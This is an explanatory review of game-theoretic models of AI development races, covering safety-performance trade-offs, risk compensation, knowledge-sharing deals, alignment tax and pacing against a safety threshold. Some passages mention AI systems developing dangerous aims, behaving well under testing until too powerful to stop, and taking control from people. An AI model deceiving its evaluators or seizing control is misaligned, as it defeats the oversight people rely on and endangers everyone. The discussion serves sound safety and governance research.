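Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, both states see both levels, then simultaneously choose whether to wait or to deploy a version of the technology no more advanced than their own knowledge. If the race continues, each state below level 3 moves up a level with probability α.

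A "version" of a technology can be a way of using it as well as a design. One of Stafford and colleagues' examples is President Eisenhower's decision to let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This improved NATO's chance of stopping an invasion but made accidental nuclear war more likely. The bombs were the same under either policy, so labelling them safe or unsafe would not have distinguished the two policies.

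An attempt to deploy ends in one of three ways:

- It causes a disaster with probability δ₀ if the state deploys the most advanced version it can, and with a lower probability δ₁ if it deploys one level below that.
- It fails harmlessly with probability σ₁ for a level 1 version and a lower probability σ₂ for a level 2 version.
- Otherwise, the state wins the race.

The state with the more advanced version goes first, and the other gets a turn only if that attempt fails harmlessly. If both deploy the same level, a coin toss decides who goes first. A state at level 3 can no longer fail or cause a disaster.

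The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 in a disaster. As before, e is enmity, which is always below 1. The results depend on enmity, on how much each state knows compared with its rival, and on the severity of the safety-performance trade-off, which is how much extra risk a state must accept for a better chance of winning.

Stafford and colleagues look for equilibria in which both states follow the same rule and respond only to current knowledge levels, so neither state punishes the other for past actions. When there are several such equilibria, they report the safest.

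### When states wait and when a laggard gambles

Suppose both states are at level 2. If both wait for level 3, each has an even chance of winning, worth −e/2. A state that deploys a level 1 version instead can expect −δ₁ − σ₁e/2, because it risks a disaster and goes back to waiting if the attempt fails harmlessly. Waiting is at least as good when

e(1 − σ₁) ≤ 2δ₁.

Stafford and colleagues use "low-tech performance" to mean 1 − σ₁, the chance that a level 1 version ends the race, whether in victory or disaster. If enmity or low-tech performance is low enough, both states wait until the technology is safe.

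A laggard at level 1 faces a different choice if it expects to lose. Deploying now turns the loss into a win with probability 1 − δ₀ − σ₁, which gains it e. It also turns the loss into a disaster with probability δ₀, which costs it a further 1 − e. It therefore gambles when

(1 − δ₀ − σ₁)e > δ₀(1 − e)
e > δ₀ / (1 − σ₁).

In one of their charts, Stafford and colleagues set δ₀ = 0.11, δ₁ = 0.01, σ₂ = 0.75 and α = 0.01. If low-tech performance is 0.14, each attempt by the laggard has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. The laggard still gambles once enmity exceeds about 0.79, because at that level a disaster is only slightly worse than losing. Solving the whole game with these numbers gives the following risks.

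| Enmity | What the states do | Disaster risk, one state behind | Disaster risk, states tied at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Both wait for level 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | Both wait unless they become tied, then deploy level 1 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.70 | The leader deploys level 1, and the laggard waits to catch up | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.95 | Both deploy level 1 | 41% | 6.8% |

In the last row, the laggard would deploy level 1 whether or not it caught up. But each level 1 deployment carries a 1 percent risk for a state with level 2 knowledge and an 11 percent risk for a state with level 1 knowledge. Labeling level 1 technology "unsafe" would hide this difference, and also the fact that helping a capable, hostile laggard catch up could cut the total risk from 41 to 7 percent.

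In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the closest races are the most dangerous when capabilities are public. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, however, a laggard can win by luck while still behind, and one that catches up has a safer way to compete.

The gamble does require extreme enmity in this example. A state would have to think that losing was at least 79 percent as bad as a disaster that ruined both sides. That is hard to believe if the disaster is human extinction, but easier if it is a large, survivable accident. Better low-tech performance lowers the threshold.

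This makes partial help for a laggard dangerous. At an enmity of 0.85, a laggard whose technology would end the race 12 percent of the time prefers to wait, but at 14 percent it gambles. Stafford and colleagues say other countries might make a race safer by helping a capable laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They think reducing enmity, which never raises the risk in their model, may be more effective.

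The paper reports similar patterns when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, when there are more than two states, and when even level 3 carries some risk. The support for these extensions comes largely from numerical examples, which cover only the values the team tried.

### When better safety raises the risk

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a technology has become safer. Stafford and colleagues show how it can outweigh the benefit of safety research. In another chart, they vary δ₀, the risk of deploying the most advanced version available, while holding e = 0.3, δ₁ = 0.05, σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.05 and α = 0.25 fixed.

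Take two states tied at level 2. If both deploy level 1, the chance of a disaster in one period is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. A quarter of the time, neither attempt ends the race, and both states then remain at level 2 with probability 0.75² = 0.5625. The total risk is therefore

0.075 / (1 − 0.25 × 0.5625) ≈ 0.087, or 8.7 percent.

Each state's expected payoff is then −0.224. A state that switches to level 2 while its rival stays at level 1 has an expected payoff of −δ₀ − 0.014, so it has no reason to switch if δ₀ is at least 0.21. If δ₀ is lower, both states deploy level 2.

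| Disaster risk of level 2 (δ₀) | What both states deploy | Total disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Level 1 | 8.7% |
| 22% | Level 1 | 8.7% |
| 20% | Level 2 | 21.0% |
| 15% | Level 2 | 15.8% |
| 10% | Level 2 | 10.5% |
| 8% | Level 2 | 8.4% |

Research that cuts the risk of level 2 from 22 to 20 percent thus more than doubles the total risk. The risk of level 2 has to fall to about 8 percent before the states are any safer than at the start. A regulator who called level 2 "unsafe" at both 22 and 20 percent would record no change, although both states had begun to use level 2.

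Stafford and colleagues prove that this pattern occurs under certain conditions when states are tied, and find it numerically when one state is behind. With the same settings, the laggard is willing to wait only if δ₀ is above about 17 percent, and the leader only if it is above about 20 percent.

Higher enmity makes safety research more likely to help. If e is 0.6, tied states deploy level 2 unless its risk is at least 34 percent. Cutting that risk from 30 to 22 percent lowers the total risk from 31.5 to 23.1 percent, because the states would deploy level 2 in either case. If e is 0.3, the same research leaves the total risk at 8.7 percent, still far below the 23.1 percent that the more hostile states face after the research.

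The result also depends on reporting only the safest equilibrium. In this example, both states deploying level 2 is an equilibrium even when level 2's risk is above 21 percent. A state that deploys level 1 against a level 2 rival seldom gets a turn, so it gains little by being careful alone. If the states were already in this equilibrium, cutting level 2's risk from 22 to 20 percent would lower the total risk from 23.1 to 21.0 percent. Safety research raises the total risk only if the states were previously in the safer equilibrium.

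Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a small advance in safety until they have made a larger one. They give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have refrained from fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement might persuade governments to use them while the risk was still substantial. But to follow this advice, a researcher would need to know which weapons governments were holding back, and how far the risk would have to fall before they used them. If states already use the dangerous version, delaying a safety improvement only prolongs the risk.

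### Spending safety on performance

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states choose among a few fixed levels. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore a related model in which performance varies continuously. Modeling Cooperation, the research group that built the app with Trager, explains it in an August 2022 post, *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*.

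The post uses graphs instead of equations, but *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, from an overlapping team, gives functions for the same trade-off. A developer divides its resources between safety (Xₛ) and performance (Xₚ), and produces

performance: p = B × Xₚ^β
safety: s = A × Xₛ^a × p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive each kind of research is, and the exponents α and β set how quickly its returns diminish. The parameter θ measures how severe the trade-off is. If θ is 2, doubling performance divides safety by four.

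A simple case shows how developers can use a safety breakthrough to increase performance rather than reduce risk. Suppose two equal developers have fixed research budgets and choose only how powerful a version to deploy. Each one's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Let s be the winner's odds of avoiding disaster, so the risk of disaster is 1/(1 + s), and suppose losing is as bad as a disaster.

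If a developer raises its performance by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5 percent of its current value. Its chance of avoiding disaster falls by θ × risk percent. The developer stops when the two are equal:

θ × risk = 0.5
risk = 1 / (2θ).

With θ = 2, the risk is 25 percent. It does not depend on A, so better safety research does not change it. If s = 3/p² at first, each developer chooses p = 1, where the odds of avoiding disaster are 3 to 1. A breakthrough then makes every version four times as safe, so s = 12/p². At p = 1 the risk would fall to 7.7 percent, but each developer raises its performance to 2, and the risk returns to 25 percent.

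Someone who tested the original version after the breakthrough might correctly call it safe, but neither developer would still be using that version.

Developers cannot always turn the whole safety gain into performance. Modeling Cooperation describe a "performance boundary", beyond which further performance is too costly to pursue. If the boundary in this example is 1.5, the breakthrough lowers the risk to 15.8 percent, because developers reach the boundary before they use up the gain. Making every version nine times as safe would lower the risk to 7.7 percent. But improvements up to a factor of 2.25 would still not lower it.

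The group concludes that safety research may help most when developers are careless, since careless developers are already at the boundary. It also lists three other ways for research to reduce risk:

- Some safety methods work less well on more powerful systems. These make extra performance more costly in safety, which raises θ. If θ rises from 2 to 3 in the example, the risk falls from 25 to 17 percent.
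- Improving only the leader's safety can help. If just one of the two developers makes its versions four times as safe, it wins more often and the total risk falls slightly, to 24 percent.
- When the leader is at its performance boundary, improving the laggard's safety can also reduce risk, since the leader can't respond by raising its own performance.

The post gives less weight than *Safety Not Guaranteed* to the possibility that safety research raises the total risk, even though Stafford, Trager and Dafoe helped create both models. It says this outcome requires restrictive assumptions and is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The difference probably comes partly from the fixed levels in the earlier example, where a small improvement can lead a state to jump to a much more dangerous version. Developers who can adjust gradually may take on enough extra risk to cancel a safety gain,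 but no more.

The post says that risk compensation removes only part of the benefit of most familiar safety devices, such as seatbelts and bicycle helmets. It argues that competition makes AI different, but offers no data on how AI developers respond when safety becomes easier to achieve. Whether a developer adopts a precaution may also depend largely on factors outside the trade-off. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* says that lost usefulness is an important predictor of whether a measure is politically feasible, but might account for less than half of what determines feasibility.

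### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

The states in these models respond to risk but do not make deals with each other. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager ask whether a leader could persuade a laggard to stay out of the race by sharing some of its knowledge. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

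In each period, two states choose whether to do research. Research costs money and may produce a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states. Ordinary discoveries bring a steady benefit, which is larger for a state that has one to itself. Eventually a discovery turns out to be "transformative AI", which gives the state that made it a lasting advantage and does lasting harm to the other.

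Under the deal, the laggard stops researching. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery to itself. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to acting as they would have without it, which usually means racing. The deal makes the leader certain to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets knowledge without doing research, and both face half as many accidents per period as when both do research.

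The deal holds only if neither state would rather race. In Stafford and Trager's main example, a researching state makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods, and each advance at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being transformative AI. A laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it could easily win. When the gap is three or more, the leader prefers to race because it has little to fear. The deal therefore holds only when the gap is two, a result Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks effect".

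They give a set of conditions that produce it: discoveries are frequent, any one of them is unlikely to be transformative AI, ordinary discoveries bring a moderate benefit, and the difference between winning and losing is large. In the example, losing leaves a player worse off by 4 per period. If that figure is only 1, the leader won't share at any gap, because it has too little to lose from a race. Greater fear of losing can therefore make this deal easier to reach, whereas in Papenhausen's game it made a mutual pause harder to reach.

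When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up on its own or accepts the deal, so there is no race. When ordinary discoveries are very valuable, no deal works, whatever the size of the gap.

In some cases, paying the laggard to stay out of the race is less reliable than sharing knowledge with it. While the laggard does no research, the leader pulls further ahead, until it no longer needs to pay. A laggard that foresees this has a reason to start racing early, and a leader that expects this has less reason to pay at all. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to return to the race. Payments can work in other cases, including some where sharing knowledge cannot.

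Stafford and Trager also consider cases where one state can hide its actions. In one version the laggard can research in secret. In another the leader can conceal discoveries, so the deal requires the leader to share something at fixed intervals instead. Deals remain possible for some parameter values in both versions. Stafford and Trager don't report a version in which both states can cheat secretly, which would be closer to a race between real governments.

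Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology, but many countries refused to accept a permanent division between nuclear powers and the rest. The superpowers revised the treaty to guarantee access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

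The case shows that technology sharing helped win support for the treaty. It is weaker evidence for the model, because security guarantees from allies also discouraged countries from building weapons. The nuclear powers also already had their weapons, whereas the laggard in the AI model has to let its rival win something nobody has yet and trust that losing won't be worse than it expects.

Two simplifications also leave out risks that matter for AI. Transformative AI can't cause a disaster in this model, so a successful deal prevents accidents along the way without making the final system safer. The laggard also runs no risk from knowledge that the leader has already tested, which in effect labels that knowledge "safe". The label fits civilian nuclear technology if the danger is a reactor accident, but the same knowledge can help a country build a bomb. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding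 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of those studies found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

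## Strategy without equations: cautious developers, dangerous systems and the price of safety

Holden Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* (2022) describes the same race without payoffs or equilibria. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumes that AI systems able to automate scientific research may arrive this century, that they might develop dangerous aims of their own, and that it may be hard to tell which ones have. He compares developers to racers crossing a minefield where a single mine could endanger them all.

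### Cautious and incautious developers

Karnofsky divides developers into cautious ones, who take this danger very seriously, and incautious ones, who don't. He mostly treats AI systems as either dangerous or safe. He hopes that the cautious developers will together always have enough power to "contain" the incautious ones, by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or preventing those systems from causing a catastrophe. Cautious developers can't drop out, because the incautious ones would then probably end up with the most powerful systems. They have to move fast enough to avoid being overpowered, but slowly enough not to cause a disaster themselves.

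The next system from Northgate, a hypothetical cautious developer, may be powerful enough to cause a disaster, and a less cautious rival is about a year behind. As long as the system might be dangerous, Karnofsky advises Northgate to work on making it safe and to look for evidence of danger that could persuade others to slow down. Northgate should also seek a deal, or even a merger, with any rival that would like to slow down too. It should share its safety methods but guard the system's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. It should also support government efforts to find and stop dangerous projects elsewhere. Once Northgate is confident its system is safe, it should deploy the system urgently, for example to repair security holes before someone else's dangerous system can exploit them.

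In a footnote, Karnofsky says that in theory a developer should deploy when the risks of not deploying are greater than the risks of deploying. Sorting systems into safe and unsafe isn't enough to apply this rule. Suppose Northgate puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent if it deploys and 15 percent if it leaves the field to its rival. Under the rule, it should deploy a system that few people would call safe. If the chance of disaster from waiting were only 5 percent, Northgate should wait, even though its system would be the same. Karnofsky warns that developers will tend to think their own systems safer than anyone else's, which is the belief behind Tan's saviour premium.

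The "incautious" category also includes developers with different motives. In the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky says that some developers don't believe in the risk, while others may accept it for the chance of a huge success. Evidence of danger might persuade the disbelievers, but it would do little to deter developers who already accept the risk, so cautious developers would have to contain that second group some other way.

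Karnofsky concludes that the AI race isn't primarily a coordination problem, and that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the field. He has a stake in this, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president. But his conclusion fits the two-by-two game, where one developer with a low estimate of the risk is enough to start a race.

### The alignment tax

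Whether developers take precautions depends partly on what the precautions cost. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines the alignment tax, or safety tax, as the extra cost of building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. "Aligned" here means roughly that the system behaves as its developers intend. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes finding ways to pay the tax, such as helping developers coordinate, from research that reduces it.

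Jan Leike, who was leading a safety team at OpenAI, proposed measuring the tax as the percentage of extra computing power a more aligned model needs at run time to recover the performance it lost. Suppose Northgate's aligned model has to produce four answers and pick the best on a tenth of its tasks, and needs only one answer on the rest. It uses 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times as much computing power, so the tax is 30 percent. (Leike's post gave 40 percent for this case, and a reader corrected the arithmetic.) The measure covers the computing power used to run the model but leaves out the research that made it safer.

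In 2022, Karnofsky expected the situation to be nerve-wracking even if a safe system took only about 10 percent more effort than a dangerous one, because so many developers might skip the extra work. If each of ten developers independently had a 90 percent chance of doing it, all ten would do it only 35 percent of the time. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he is more hopeful about reducing the extra effort. He argues that a company can work on a precaution early and make it cheap enough for competitors to adopt, much as subsidised research helped make solar power competitive.

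### A tax that varies with capability

The safety tax changes as a technology becomes more powerful, which a single percentage can't show. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) starts by distinguishing problems that people can solve once from problems that keep returning, though most problems have elements of both. Fire-resistant materials, for example, still work in much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. Computer security needs constant effort because new infrastructure creates new ways to attack it.

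A safety tax function gives the amount of safety a technology needs at each level of capability. Cotton-Barratt measures both by the total resources invested in each so far, so the tax is a ratio. If Northgate has spent $1 billion on capability and needs to have spent $50 million on safety, its tax is 5 percent.

Cotton-Barratt first draws a single line between safe and unsafe, then replaces it with a set of contours, because some risk always remains and more investment can reduce it. Each contour shows the investment needed to keep risk at a given level. The table gives invented contours for Northgate's technology, with the tax in brackets.

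| Total capability spending | Safety spending for 60% risk | For 20% risk | For 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million (0.5%) | $30 million (3%) | $50 million (5%) |
| $2 billion | $100 million (5%) | $300 million (15%) | $600 million (30%) |
| $10 billion | $200 million (2%) | $500 million (5%) | $800 million (8%) |

Northgate has spent $1 billion on capability and $50 million on safety, and its risk is 10 percent. Its next system will bring total capability spending to $2 billion. If Northgate keeps its safety tax, the ratio of safety spending to capability spending, at 5 percent, its risk will rise to 60 percent. To keep the risk at 10 percent, it must spend another $550 million on safety alongside the additional $1 billion on capability. By the time capability spending reaches $10 billion, the tax has fallen to 8 percent because Northgate has already paid for most of the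 safety research.

Cotton-Barratt expects many technologies to have a peak like this one. A weak technology needs little protection, and for a mature one developers pay only the routine cost of applying known methods. In between, they also have to pay for finding those methods. The height of the peak probably matters most for coordination. Developers should find it fairly easy to keep paying a tax that never exceeds 0.1 percent of capability spending, but a tax of 1,000 times capability spending would take very serious coordination. A sudden peak may also be harder to meet than a gradual one. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the peak for AI will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

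Money may not be enough to get over the peak. Cotton-Barratt notes that some safety work may have to wait until systems reach a certain level of capability, and that some may take time. Northgate could have the $550 million and still be unable to spend it usefully before its rival catches up.

### Keeping capability within the safety range

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a developer's position with two points on a scale of capability. The "capability frontier" is the most powerful system the developer has built or deployed. The "safety range" extends up to the most powerful system it can build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range.

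Carlsmith says this requires three abilities. Safety progress extends the range. Risk evaluation is how a developer learns where the range ends and where its next system will fall. Capability restraint lets the developer stop or change course in time. Carlsmith compares the task to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

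If Northgate accepts a 10 percent risk, its safety range ends exactly at its current frontier, so it must hold back the next system until it has made more safety progress. Raising its total safety spending to $300 million would bring the next system within range if it accepted a 20 percent risk, but not if it accepted only 10 percent.

Carlsmith acknowledges that safe deployment isn't a binary and says the model works with any standard of safety. That is true for a single developer, but several developers could each stay within their own safety range while the total risk grew. Carlsmith notes that the model leaves out interactions between the risks from different developers.

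A reader of *AI for AI safety*, the next essay in Carlsmith's series, objected that an AI system's safety depends on much more than its capability. Carlsmith also warns, in the later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, against relying too much on a single scale of capability when thinking about AI. Narrower systems, or systems that act less independently, might bring many of the same benefits with less danger. Northgate may therefore be able to build a different kind of system instead of building its next one or waiting.

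### Three "safe" projects and one "unsafe" one

Suppose a regulator calls a project safe if its risk of disaster is at most 10 percent. Three projects at exactly 10 percent all pass. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or about 27 percent.

A single project with a 20 percent risk would fail the test, although it is less dangerous than the three approved projects combined. To keep the total risk from three projects at 10 percent, the regulator would have to limit each one to about 3.5 percent.

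The 27 percent figure holds only if the three projects fail independently. If they all rely on the same safety method, one hidden flaw could make them all fail together, and the total risk would then be only 10 percent. Real projects probably lie in between. Carlsmith, who also works at Anthropic, suggests that one developer's failure to align its systems may not be fully correlated with another's. Suppose the three projects have some chance of sharing the same fate, and otherwise succeed or fail independently. Together they are riskier than the single 20 percent project as long as that chance is below about 42 percent.

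The calculation also assumes that all three projects go ahead. Karnofsky hopes that the first safe system will help contain the others. If the first project to deploy has a 50 percent chance of stopping the other two when it succeeds, the total risk falls to about 19 percent, just below that of the single unsafe project. So a regulator needs to know how many projects there are, how similar they are and whether one can stop another, and labelling each project separately doesn't provide this information.

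A pass mark also distorts incentives. If Northgate raises its safety spending from $100 million to $300 million, it cuts the risk of its next system from 60 to 20 percent, but the system is "unsafe" under the 10 percent rule either way. Another $300 million would cut the risk by only 10 more percentage points, to 10 percent, but would earn approval. If Northgate can't afford the full $600 million, the rule gives it no reason to make the first, much larger cut. That cut is valuable only if Northgate doesn't use the extra safety to deploy a more powerful system, as developers sometimes do in Stafford and colleagues' model.

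Graded risk also helps in deciding how long to wait. Carlsmith weighs how much a year's delay would reduce the risk from AI against the harm that safe superintelligence could have prevented in that year. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith uses 0.1 percent a year for the risk of existential catastrophes that don't involve AI. Even if safe superintelligence ended both, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count.

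By this reasoning, Northgate should keep waiting at a risk of 8 percent if another year would lower it to 6 percent, even though it has already passed the 10 percent test. At 12 percent, it should stop waiting if another year would lower the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, even though it would still fail the test. But these comparisons assume that everyone else waits too and that the delay has no other side effects. Carlsmith stresses that real conditions are very different.

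### When failure is all or nothing

The simplest argument for dividing systems into safe and unsafe is that some failures don't come in degrees. An AI system either takes control from people or it doesn't, and a method for preventing this might either work or fail completely. This is a reason to treat the outcome as binary, but the risk is still a matter of degree for someone who can't tell in advance which outcome will occur.

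Northgate's figures are compatible with a sharp line between safe and unsafe systems. Suppose its next system will be perfectly safe if Northgate spends at least a certain amount on safety and will end in disaster otherwise, but nobody knows the amount. If Northgate thinks there is a 40 percent chance that $100 million is enough, an 80 percent chance that $300 million is enough and a 90 percent chance that $600 million is enough, its risks are 60, 20 and 10 percent, as in the table. Each increase in spending still reduces the risk. But a sharp line would weaken the three-project example if it lay in the same place for every developer. Three projects that had each spent $600 million would then all succeed or all fail, so their total risk would be 10 percent.

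Another defence is that intermediate risks are rare or don't last. *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022) calls an artificial general intelligence safe if deploying it has at most a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, takes this standard from Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence.

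Soares's 50 percent standard applies to systems powerful enough to end the period in which anyone could destroy the world with AI, since a weak system can be safe and useless. He isn't claiming that a 49 percent risk is acceptable, but he thinks a developer who got the risk of such a system below 50 percent would have solved most of the alignment problem and could then easily reduce the risk much further. Yudkowsky guesses that getting below 5 percent would take only slightly more effort. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the 50 percent and 5 percent risk contours would lie close together. Cotton-Barratt expects this when people understand a problem well, but suggests that the contours for AI may be far apart because people know so little about how hard the problem is.

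Soares compares such a system to a randomized circuit that gives the right answer 51 percent of the time. The majority answer from about 6,800 runs of the circuit would be right about 95 percent of the time. This works because the errors are independent and a wrong answer on any one run does no harm. Nobody can deploy a system 6,800 times if one failure might kill a billion people, and every copy of a misaligned system may have the same flaw.

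David Johnston, a reader of the post, raised this problem by asking whose 50 percent it was. He also asked whether two such systems, deployed in parallel universes with minor random differences, would both cause the catastrophe only 25 percent of the time. They would if the 50 percent described independent chance events. If it described ignorance about whether the method worked, both systems would nearly always succeed or fail together, and repetition would achieve nothing.

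A better version of Soares's argument relies on testing. Suppose Northgate thinks its method is equally likely to be good, leaving a 2 percent risk, or bad, leaving a 98 percent risk, so its overall estimate is 50 percent. It then runs a test that good systems pass 90 percent of the time and bad ones 10 percent of the time. If its system passes, the estimated risk falls to about 12 percent, and a second, independent pass lowers it to about 3 percent. The risk falls quickly, as Soares expects, provided Northgate doesn't deploy a system that fails.

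But Karnofsky assumes in his minefield that such tests are hard to find, because training might teach a dangerous system to behave well until it is too powerful to stop. If bad systems pass 80 percent of the time, a pass lowers Northgate's estimate of the risk only from 50 to 47 percent. The method is either good or bad, but Northgate has to decide what to do while the risk is almost one half.

Karnofsky's more recent answer about when to pause allows for this situation. Speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, he told 80,000 Hours that he saw no good reason to pause if there was a strong enough case that a system wasn't trying to take over. He would stop if a system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. Between these cases, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve, such as whether it would lead governments to regulate or other companies to stop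 too.

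## Fudenberg and Koh: racing or pacing against a moving safety threshold

Carlsmith's developer tries to keep its most powerful system inside a safety range that grows over time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two competing firms would do this voluntarily.

### Threshold, hazard and profits

At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. Firms at full speed therefore pull away from the threshold, and firms on the threshold can stay there by developing at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

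The hazard is zero up to the threshold, the model's sharp line between safe and unsafe systems. Above it, the hazard starts at λ₀ and may rise with the more advanced firm's distance from the threshold. A disaster hits both firms, even if one of them never crossed it.

A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's:

profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

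Suppose one unit of capability is what a firm can develop in a year at full speed, with α = 0.15 and β = 0.05. An extra unit raises a firm's profit by 16 percent, and an extra unit for its rival lowers the firm's profit by 5 percent. If both firms advance by one unit, each still earns more, by about 10.5 percent, because α is greater than β.

### What racing and pacing are worth

In the racing profile, both firms develop at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, two firms that are level and below the threshold race up to it and then pace. If they are slightly above it, both pause until safety catches up, and if they are far above it, they race forever. When one firm is behind, it develops at full speed to catch up. The leader plays its best response to that plan, which may be to slow down at once, to race for a while and then slow down, or to race forever.

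Suppose both firms start level on the threshold and the hazard above it is flat, so that it stays at λ₀ at any distance. If they pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). If they race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. With a discount rate of r, the two paths are worth

pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ₀)

times a firm's initial annual profit. Setting these equal gives a break-even hazard of (1 − g)(α − β). With r = 0.2, α − β = 0.1 and g = 0.5, it is 0.05, or 5 percent a year.

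| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.7 | 7.7 | 26% |
| 5% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 39% |
| 6% | 6.7 | 6.3 | 45% |
| 10% | 6.7 | 5.0 | 63% |

At break-even, firms are indifferent between no risk and a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years. Heavy discounting partly explains this, as does the assumption that a disaster costs firms only their profits.

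### Three regions

The break-even hazard compares two paths that the firms would have to take together, and neither firm can choose a joint path alone. It is the hazard at which pacing becomes an equilibrium, but racing does not stop being an equilibrium there. Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem gives a second, higher cutoff:

| Hazard | With α = 0.15, β = 0.05 and g = 0.5 | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
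| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 5% to 7.5% | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 7.5% | Pacing only |

A firm that races from the threshold can never fall behind, because its rival can't develop any faster. Whatever the rival does, the firm earns at least what it would earn if both raced. If that is more than pacing would bring, no pacing arrangement can last.

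The second cutoff is higher because a firm gives up more growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. When both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slowdown makes up for part of the loss. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − g)α, so it will slow down only if the hazard it avoids is larger than that.

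The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so it depends on how much a rival's progress hurts. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, pacing still becomes possible at 5 percent, but racing remains an equilibrium up to 15 percent.

Between the cutoffs, the firms face something close to a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm on the threshold has a small lead. Racing immediately is worth 0.345 times its initial rate of profit. Slowing down until its rival catches up is worth 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing, and about 0.370 by the formulas if the rival then paces. So the leader gains from slowing down only if its rival reciprocates, though it loses very little otherwise.

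When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the same cutoffs but replace λ₀ with an "effective hazard", the flat hazard that would make racing worth the same. In the example with g = 0.5, a hazard that starts at zero and rises by about 1.9 percentage points per unit of distance has an effective hazard of 5 percent.

### How safe is "pacing only"?

The name of the third region suggests a stronger result than the theorem proves. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing in every situation stops being an equilibrium, because a firm with a lead would gain by slowing down. A firm level with a racing rival lacks this incentive, because slowing down would put it behind without reducing the disaster risk, which the rival would then set. In a later version of the model, which tests only whether a firm would gain by changing its plan at the start, joint racing from a tie is an equilibrium at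 every hazard.

The pacing profile doesn't always lead to pacing, either. Two level firms above the threshold pause only if safety will catch up soon enough. In the example, they will wait up to about seven months at a hazard of 6 percent, and up to about 2.3 years at 10 percent, which is well inside the third region. If the wait would be longer, they race forever, and under a constant hazard a disaster is then certain eventually. The model therefore gives more reason for optimism about firms still at the threshold than about firms already above it.

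So far the firms have responded only to current positions. They can also respond to past behavior, by pacing until one of them stops and then racing forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat sustains pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing and the hazard never exceeds the second cutoff, even under more general profit functions. The threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium at those hazard levels.

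Responding to the past can also make cooperation riskier. If the hazard is between the cutoffs and r + λ₀ is less than α, both firms can earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. But they then accept a risk of disaster that pacing would have avoided.

### Faster safety progress

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because firms that pace give up less growth. Suppose the hazard is 4 percent and the other numbers are unchanged.

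| Speed of safety, g | Cutoffs | Equilibria at a 4% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% and 7.5% | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 3% and 4.5% | Racing and pacing |
| 0.8 | 2% and 3% | Pacing only |

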